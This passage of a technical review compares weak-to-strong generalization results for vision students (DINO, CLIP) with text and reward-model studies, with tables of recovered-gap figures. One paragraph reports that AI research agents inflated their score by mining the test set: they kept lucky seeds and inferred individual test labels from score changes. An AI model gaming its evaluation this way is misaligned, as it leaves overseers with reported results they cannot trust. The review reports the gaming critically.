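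Every method remained far below the ceiling. On iWildCam, the best student reached 55%, compared with 95% for the same probe trained on correct labels. The random split may have raised this ceiling, because photographs from the same camera appear in both the training and test images. A probe trained on correct labels can learn which animals visit a particular place, and camera traps often take several nearly identical pictures in a row. AlexNet had never seen these locations. Testing on cameras also new to the student would probably lower the ceiling and show how much of the gap comes from the shared cameras.

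### More varied supervisors and other networks

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNets that differ only in their seeds are a poor imitation of human experts with different backgrounds, so they also tried an AlexNet, a ResNet-18 and a SqueezeNet (another compact network) as the three supervisors. Average PGR was 9.7% with RAVEN and 3.3% with equal weights. Most of RAVEN's lead came from FMoW, where its accuracy was 24.3%, against 18.6% for equal weights. On iWildCam the two were almost tied, at 49.9% and 49.6%.

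In another test, the supervisors were AlexNets, each trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or years. PGR averaged −2.1% for naive training, 5.5% for equal weights and 10.5% for RAVEN. On iWildCam, the naive student scored 48.4%, compared with its supervisors' average of 53.8%, a much larger drop than any in the ImageNet-C experiment.

With other pairs of networks, RAVEN's advantage was smaller. Jeon and colleagues used ResNet-18 or SqueezeNet to supervise a small DINO transformer or a large DINOv2 one. RAVEN's average PGR was between 19% and 31%, only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points above the best alternative. In two of the four cases, that alternative was the ordinary confidence loss with a single supervisor. Naive training recovered 14% to 27% of the performance gap with these pairs, compared with almost none with AlexNet and ViT-B/8 in the main experiment.

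### Seven methods on ordinary ImageNet

Jeon and colleagues also ran the methods on ordinary ImageNet, without a distribution shift. Every method used the same AlexNets and the same ViT-B/8 student, so this is the most direct comparison of the methods from the earlier experiments. The AlexNets had retrained heads and averaged 54.90% accuracy, slightly below the 56.6% of OpenAI's AlexNet. The ceiling was 74.49%.

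| Method | Supervisors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 65.72% | 55.4% |
| Naive training | 1 | 66.83% | 61.0% |
| Equal average | 3 | 67.11% | 62.0% |
| AdaptConf | 1 | 67.88% | 65.9% |
| RAVEN | 3 | 67.90% | 66.3% |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 68.26% | 68.1% |
| RAVEN | 7 | 68.35% | 68.6% |
| Co-supervision | 7 | 68.60% | 69.5% |

Naive training improves on AlexNet by 11.9 points, and the best of the other methods adds only 1.8 more. The order of the top four methods is uncertain. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 0.2 points, by the same estimate as for Guo and colleagues' results. The confidence loss is well ahead of naive training, but it leads AdaptConf and trails co-supervision by less than two standard errors each.

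The results give little reason to choose the more complicated methods when there is no shift. The confidence loss achieves four fifths of co-supervision's gain over naive training with one AlexNet instead of seven (presumably one generalist, two specialists and then four narrower ones). Co-supervision's gain of 8.6 PGR points is also smaller than the 15 or more in Liu and Alahi's own experiment, where the generalist was undertrained and the last round used eight specialists.

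Picking the best AlexNet makes little difference for RAVEN on ImageNet, because the AlexNets' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 6.6 on iWildCam. Averaging three of them also helps only slightly, probably because their convolutional layers came from the same pretrained network and they make many of the same mistakes.

The table omits a Bayesian method of combining three supervisors, which other researchers had developed for text. It reached only 49.98%, almost 5 points below AlexNet. Jeon and colleagues had to write the code for it themselves, so the low score may reflect their implementation more than the method.

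### Students that learned from captions

DINO learned from photographs alone, whereas CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from images and their captions on the web. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training moves each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify an image without further training by converting phrases such as "a photo of a lynx" into numbers and picking the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's.

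Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used residual networks and vision transformers to supervise CLIP on DomainNet, which has images from 345 categories in six styles. The supervisor and the student had different pretraining. Each style was a separate task, so a supervisor trained on sketches labelled other sketches, with no distribution shift. Li and colleagues didn't test a shift between styles, such as a supervisor trained on photographs labelling sketches, though DomainNet would allow it.

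They compared three ways of training the student:

- A linear probe uses only CLIP's image features and ignores the category names.
- Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers that training can adjust. CLIP's text network then combines them with each category name.
- Class prototype learning, their own method, stores one list of numbers per category. Each list starts as CLIP's version of "a photo of a" followed by the category name, and training then adjusts it directly.

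If $c_k$ is the prototype for category $k$ and $r$ is the image's features, the category's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$z_k=\frac{c_k\cdot r}{\|c_k\|\,\|r\|}$$

Li and colleagues trained the prototypes by plain distillation, matching the supervisor's softened probabilities. They tested the other two kinds of student with hard labels, distillation, the confidence loss and AdaptConf. The results are averages over five runs.

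The last column in the table shows the accuracy that *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024) reports for CLIP ViT-B/16 with no supervisor and no further training. Li and colleagues don't identify the CLIP version in their main experiment, so the comparison is only rough. The PGRs are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Style | Supervisor | Probe, hard labels | Probe, distillation | Prototypes | Strong ceiling | PGR, prototypes | Untrained CLIP |
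|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15% | 66.97% | 70.69% | 73.10% | 74.27% | 84% | 71.4% |
| Infographics | 31.71% | 30.55% | 35.78% | 46.14% | 50.84% | 75% | 48.7% |
| Paintings | 67.90% | 64.90% | 68.28% | 71.80% | 72.24% | 90% | 59.3% |
| Quick drawings | 46.70% | 45.59% | 48.15% | 47.96% | 49.92% | 39% | 13.1% |
| Photographs | 85.10% | 82.69% | 83.66% | 85.41% | 85.34% | 129% | – |
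| Sketches | 52.26% | 55.28% | 59.88% | 64.01% | 66.64% | 82% | 64.2% |

The prototypes averaged 64.74%, 3.67 points more than the best alternative, a linear probe trained by distillation. The PGR for photographs means little, because the supervisor and the ceiling are only 0.24 points apart.

With hard labels, the linear probe did worse than its supervisor on five of the six styles, so a student can underperform even when its supervisor was trained on the same style of image. One likely reason is that the student had less training data. The clip-art supervisor trained on 33,525 correct labels, while its student trained on about 9,300 weak ones, or 27 per category.

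Much of the prototypes' advantage probably comes from the category names. On clip art, infographics and sketches, the students ended within 3 points of untrained CLIP, and on infographics they were below it. The prototypes did no better than a linear probe on quick drawings, the style that CLIP recognises worst from names alone. Relying on the names is a direct form of what Burns and colleagues called pretraining leakage, because people wrote captions naming the objects that the student later had to recognise. The result on paintings, 71.8% against 59.3% for untrained CLIP, is better evidence that the supervisor contributed something.

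But a good starting point can't be the whole explanation, because prompt tuning also uses the category names, and with distillation it reached only 36.0% on infographics, far below untrained CLIP. Training on weak labels can evidently destroy knowledge the student already has, and the prototypes seem to preserve more of it. Starting the prototypes from random values would show how much the names contribute, but Li and colleagues don't report trying this.

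The clip art experiment used five supervisor networks with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and their prototype students had accuracies from 71.8% to 72.5%. (The published results label these students BLIP, the name of another image-and-text model, but the ceiling is the same as CLIP's.) The least accurate supervisor gave a PGR of 90% and the most accurate 63%, although their students were almost equally good. A high PGR in this experiment therefore mostly reflects what the student could do beforehand. Linear probes trained by distillation depended more on the supervisor, with accuracies from 65.9% to 71.5%.

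The confidence loss worked well on ImageNet but badly with CLIP's linear probes. On infographics it reached 18.4%, compared with 35.8% for plain distillation and 31.7% for the supervisor. AdaptConf avoided this drop but averaged 60.7% over the six styles, slightly below plain distillation's 61.1%. On OfficeHome, a smaller collection of everyday objects in four styles, both confidence losses beat plain distillation. AdaptConf with prompt tuning reached 73.2% there, second to the prototypes' 75.4%.

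## How the vision results compare with the text results

On text, the share of the performance gap that students recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task. The image students' PGRs of 42% and 58% are close to the better text results and well above the worst.

### Language benchmarks, chess and chatbot preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned the smaller ones on correct labels to serve as supervisors, then fine-tuned larger ones on the supervisors' labels.

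The 22 language benchmarks cover subjects such as ethics, sentiment and common sense, all converted to yes-or-no questions. When a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, naive training typically recovered about half of the gap, and the confidence loss recovered nearly 80%. But the median for naive training with the smallest supervisor and the largest student was only about 25%, which conflicts with the "about half" figure if that supervisor is the GPT-2-level one. "About half" better describes the largest students across a range of supervisors, since they often recovered more than 50% of the gap.

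In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game and writes the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Bootstrapping, which here passed the labels through two intermediate models, raised PGR, especially for the largest students.

The third task was reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such models to train chatbots, so this task is closest to the problem that motivated the research, but it also had the worst results. Naive training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Extra training on the unlabelled answers, combined with stopping at the best test accuracy, raised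 PGR to between 30% and 40%, but choosing that stopping point requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the benchmarks and reward modeling as an open question.

### Later experiments with open models

OpenAI's text models are not public, so other researchers have repeated the experiment with open ones. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on OpenAI's benchmarks and a few additions. It fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. PGR was always above zero on 21 of the 25 datasets, and every model was almost perfect on the other four.

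EleutherAI's figures are only partly comparable with OpenAI's, because EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy and included the confidence loss, with a weight of 0.5, in its standard setup. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In a direct comparison, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Relabelling the data with the trained student and starting again did not help consistently, and neither did dropping labels that conflicted with a probe's predictions. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks.

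Reward modeling has since received more attention. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. With Llama models, naive training recovered between 32% and 99% of the gap on the helpfulness datasets. With Qwen models, recovery ranged from −89% to more than 1,000% across all six datasets. These extremes occur where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny. On one safety dataset, the supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and the ceiling 88.05%, so the student gained 0.82 points when the gap was only 0.08. With 1,222 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

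In 2026 Anthropic used weak-to-strong training to test automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand and reached a PGR of 23% at best. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

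Most of the agents' better methods use what the student already represents. One, with a PGR of 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's features, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Another, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and combines the supervisor's labels with the untrained student's predictions. The first method would be easy to try on DINO features, in which photographs of the same category are already close together.

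The 97% figure probably overstates how well the agents' best method would do elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they also used the test set to guide their search. Some of them kept the random seeds that happened to score best, or worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. The best method did carry over to mathematics and coding tasks, which suggests it isn't only a product of such tricks. But when Wen and colleagues tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

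### The results side by side

The table gives results for naive training, except that EleutherAI's include the confidence loss and Wen and colleagues' figure is the best of their hand-tuned methods. The PGR for CLIP comes from the average accuracies of probes trained by distillation. Dashes mark results without a single published gap. The table omits co-supervised learning because its main result is an increase in PGR over one generalist supervisor. "Shifted" means that the supervisor and student learned from different kinds of data.

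| Task | Supervisor | Student | How the student trained | Gap (points) | PGR | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | DINO ResNet-50 | Probe | 7.1 | 58% | Burns and colleagues |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | DINO ViT-B/8 | Probe | 18.3 | 42% | Burns and colleagues |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | DINO ResNet-50 | Probe | 7.7 | 74% | Jeon and colleagues |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | DINO ViT-B/8 | Probe | 19.6 | 61% | Jeon and colleagues |
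| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Masked-autoencoder ViT-B | Fine-tuning | 3.2 | 62% | Guo and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | From random weights | 13.6 | 48% | Guo and colleagues |
| DomainNet, six styles | Image classifiers | CLIP | Probe | 8.1 | 32% | Li, Erfani and colleagues |
| Wildlife, tissue and satellite images, shifted | AlexNet | DINO ViT-B/8 | Probe | 31 to 51 | 1.8% | Jeon and colleagues |
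| 22 language benchmarks | GPT-2-level model | GPT-4 | Fine-tuning | – | About 50% | Burns and colleagues |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-4 family | GPT-4 family | Fine-tuning | – | About 0% to over 40% | Burns and colleagues |
| Chatbot preferences | GPT-4 family | GPT-4 family | Fine-tuning | – | About 10% | Burns and colleagues |
| 21 language datasets | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | Above 0% on all | EleutherAI |
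| Amazon reviews | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Probably a probe | 1.6 | 31% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Probably a probe | 1.7 | 53% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews, shifted | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Probably a probe | 4.0 | 11% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Probably a probe | 4.4 | 30% | Jeon and colleagues |
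| Amazon reviews, shifted | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | Probably a probe | 9.3 | 50% | Jeon and colleagues |
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer3) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 5.3 | 32% | Le and colleagues |
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 3.2 | 99% | Le and colleagues |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.08 | 1,025% | Le and colleagues |
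| Chat preferences | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Qwen3-4B-Base | Several methods | – | 23% | Wen and colleagues |

The ImageNet results all have a PGR between 42% and 74%, although their gaps range from 3 to 20 points. PGR varies much more in the text results, and the most extreme values occur where the gaps are narrowest. No text result in the table has both a gap above 10 points and a known PGR, so the wide-gap ImageNet experiments have no close text counterpart.

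### Stronger students

PGR rose with student size on the language benchmarks but fell on chess. At first, the image results resemble the chess results. With AlexNet as the supervisor, the DINO ResNet-50 had a higher PGR than the more capable ViT-B/8 in OpenAI's paper, in its released code and in the runs by Jeon and colleagues. The CIFAR-100 students supervised by MobileNetV2 in Guo and colleagues' study follow the same pattern.

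On chess, with a weak supervisor, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, while the ceiling kept rising. On ImageNet, the stronger student was clearly more accurate, but its ceiling rose even more. It therefore made better use of AlexNet's labels, as stronger students did with their supervisors' labels on the language benchmarks, although there the students' gains outpaced the growth of the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

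The use of probes doesn't seem to explain the difference in trends either. Burns and colleagues repeated part of the text experiment with frozen models, training only linear probes for both supervisor and student, and accuracy changed with student size in much the same way as with fine-tuning. A more likely reason is that the image evidence is limited. It consists of a few pairs of students that differ in architecture as well as strength, whereas the text students form a single family of many sizes. The order of the two DINO students also reverses if the ceiling comes from the full ImageNet training set.

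Jeon and colleagues also varied the student for both text and images, and their average results partly support the upward trend. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, naive PGR rose from 11% with a small Qwen student to 30% with a large one, and from 3% to 17% between two Llama students. On images, replacing a small DINO transformer with a large DINOv2 one raised PGR from 20% to 27% with a ResNet-18 supervisor but left it at 14% with SqueezeNet.

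The effect of a stronger supervisor is more consistent. PGR rose with the supervisor's ability on the language benchmarks and on chess, and Liu and Alahi found the same when they trained AlexNet's head for longer. CLIP on clip art is an exception, because its students could already do most of the task and the better supervisors left them little to gain.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Larger students agreed less on all three kinds of text task, although they had more capacity to imitate. On the benchmarks, the drop was especially clear for questions the supervisor got wrong. But agreement also fell on chess, where larger students had lower PGR, so a student that imitates less doesn't necessarily get more answers right.

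### Images and reviews in one study

Jeon and colleagues made the closest comparison between images and text by running the same methods on both. They describe their general method as training a linear layer on a frozen network and mention no exception for text classification, so the students were probably linear probes in both cases. The text task was to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the distribution shift was to reviewers absent from the supervisor's training data.

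Without a shift, the performance gap recovered (PGR) by naive training was 61% on ImageNet and 31% or 53% on the reviews. In the 53% result, the student gained only 0.9 points over its supervisor, compared with 11.9 on ImageNet. Because the gap is smaller on the reviews, a 0.1-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by about 6 percentage points there, compared with half a point on ImageNet.

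With a shift, the contrast seems to reverse. PGR averaged 1.8% on images and ranged from 11% to 50% on reviews. But the image students gained an average of 1.1 points in accuracy, while the three review students gained 0.4, 1.4 and 4.6, so only the largest review student clearly did better. Most of the difference in PGR comes from the size of the accuracy gaps to be recovered, which were 31 to 51 points on images and 4 to 9 on reviews.

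The two shifts also differed in severity. The review supervisors scored only about 1.5 points lower on new reviewers than in the unshifted test, while AlexNet's labels for wildlife photographs from new locations were more than 50 points less accurate than the ceiling. The shifted review experiments also gave the student more examples than the unshifted ones, which Jeon and colleagues say is why the shifted experiments had higher PGRs. These results therefore don't show that text students cope better with unfamiliar data.

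The ranking of methods changes between modalities as well. All figures here are PGRs, and RAVEN uses three supervisors.

| Task | Naive training | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 68% | 55% | 66% |
| Reviews, Llama 8B | 31% | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Reviews, Qwen 7B | 53% | 27% | 36% | 72% |
| Images, shifted (average) | 2% | 3% | 7% | 16% |
| Reviews, shifted, Llama 8B | 11% | 1% | 11% | 75% |
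| Reviews, shifted, Qwen 7B | 30% | 18% | 33% | 86% |
| Reviews, shifted, Qwen 14B | 50% | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The confidence loss helped on ImageNet and hurt on every set of reviews. This may be because the gap between supervisor and student is much wider on ImageNet than on the reviews. In OpenAI's text experiments, the loss was slightly harmful when that gap was small and very helpful when it was large. The shifted images don't fit this explanation, since they have the widest gaps and the loss hardly helped, probably because the labels were so poor.

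RAVEN improved on naive training in every row, but a higher PGR did not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On shifted images, it raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and reached a PGR of 16%. On shifted reviews with Llama, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points and reached a PGR of 75%.

### Why equal PGRs can mean different things

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while most of the text tasks have two possible answers. The difference in random guessing, 0.1% against 50%, doesn't itself distort PGR. If $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, we can correct each accuracy $a$ for chance:

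$$a'=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This correction subtracts the same amount from all three accuracies and divides them by the same number, so PGR stays the same. It would matter for a measure that isn't a linear function of accuracy, such as EleutherAI's ROC AUC.

The number of classes affects how easily a student can correct its supervisor's errors. Suppose the student's features can't distinguish 100 examples of one class, and the supervisor labels 40 of them correctly. With two classes, the other 60 all have the same wrong label, so the student fits the labels best by getting all 100 wrong. With 1,000 classes, the 60 errors might be spread over twelve classes, five in each. The correct label is still the most common one, so the student can get all 100 right. AlexNet's soft labels also contain far more information than the single probability of "yes" in a binary task. Both effects make the task easier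 for the image students.

With frozen features, a given PGR often represents a smaller gain in accuracy, because a probe's ceiling is often lower than a fine-tuned network's. OpenAI's text ceilings were 72% for probes and 82% for fine-tuning. If a supervisor scored 62% and its student 67%, the student would have recovered half of the gap to the probe's ceiling but only a quarter of the gap to the fine-tuned one.

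Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve a model's features, making the correct answers easier for a probe to extract. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model on weak labels, then trained a probe on it with correct labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model. A DINO probe cannot benefit in this way because it leaves the features unchanged. EleutherAI's probes did worse than fine-tuning on many datasets, but the comparison differs from OpenAI's because the probes used a middle layer of the network and were trained on labels from a fine-tuned supervisor.

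Changing the features has a cost too. Le and colleagues added a penalty, which they call ANCHOR, for moving the student's internal representations away from those of the pretrained model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first term is naive training, and the second is the average squared distance between the two models' representations of the answers. With Llama on HelpSteer3, the student's gain over its supervisor rose from 1.7 to 3.6 points at $\lambda=0.0001$ and was 2.6 points at $\lambda=0.01$. Some freedom to change the features seems better than none or too much, at least for preferences. Burns and colleagues had tried several ways of limiting changes to the student's weights and found no improvement.

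Even on one task, students with nearly the same PGR can improve by different amounts. Jeon and colleagues had a small Qwen model label medical exam questions for two medical language models. Naive PGR was 17.9% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 17.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller student gained 0.3 points out of a 1.9-point gap, while the larger gained 1.9 points out of a 10.7-point gap.

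### What the image results can tell us about reward models

ImageNet counts one label per photograph as correct, and people largely agree on labels such as "lynx", but they agree less about which of two answers is better. Le and colleagues trained a Llama reward model on the correct labels of HelpSteer3 and tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness data. It scored 61%, while the same model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 73%. The two datasets differ in their questions, their answers and how people rated them, so the 12-point gap can't be attributed only to disagreement about what is helpful. It does show that a reward model's ceiling depends on whose preferences count as correct.

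Weak supervision accounts for little of this loss. Across all transfers to a new dataset, naive students scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on the new dataset's correct labels. Models trained on the original dataset's correct labels scored 5.2 points below it. An ImageNet experiment that trains and tests all its models on the same kind of photograph cannot detect this problem, and neither can PGR measured on a single preference dataset.

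The image results are more useful as evidence about mechanisms. They suggest that a reward model wouldn't need to have seen human ratings in pretraining, as long as its features separate better answers from worse ones. In the image experiments, students of supervisors misled by backgrounds can also learn to rely on the background. Answer length could play the same role in preference data, since a weak supervisor that overrates length would make errors that are easy for a language model to copy. The preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness datasets.

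The image results can't be used to estimate how much of the gap a reward model would recover. OpenAI's students recovered about half of the gap on photographs and a tenth on preferences. Methods don't transfer reliably either. The confidence loss was among the best methods on ImageNet, but in Le and colleagues' twelve experiments without distribution shift, it left students an average of 1.6 points below the ceiling, compared with 1.0 for naive training. Bootstrapping helped on chess and on shifted images, but not in OpenAI's preliminary tests on preferences.

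Jeon and colleagues used weak models' preferences to train a chatbot, rather than only training a student to predict preferences. GPT-4o then judged how often the chatbot's answers were less harmful than those it gave before this training. Naive training recovered 23% of the gap in this win rate when the supervisors had learned from harmlessness data, and 22% when they had learned from helpfulness data and the student had three times as many examples. These figures are higher than OpenAI's 10% but well below the ImageNet results, though they measure win rate rather than accuracy.

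A reward model also has to choose well among many answers, which is harder than comparing two. Le and colleagues' naive Llama student was right about 76% of pairs from UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset, but it picked the best of four answers only 54% of the time. Training a chatbot against a reward model is a much harder test, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with a high PGR would still work well in such training. A DINO probe isn't tested in this way, since it classifies a fixed set of photographs that nobody alters to raise its scores.
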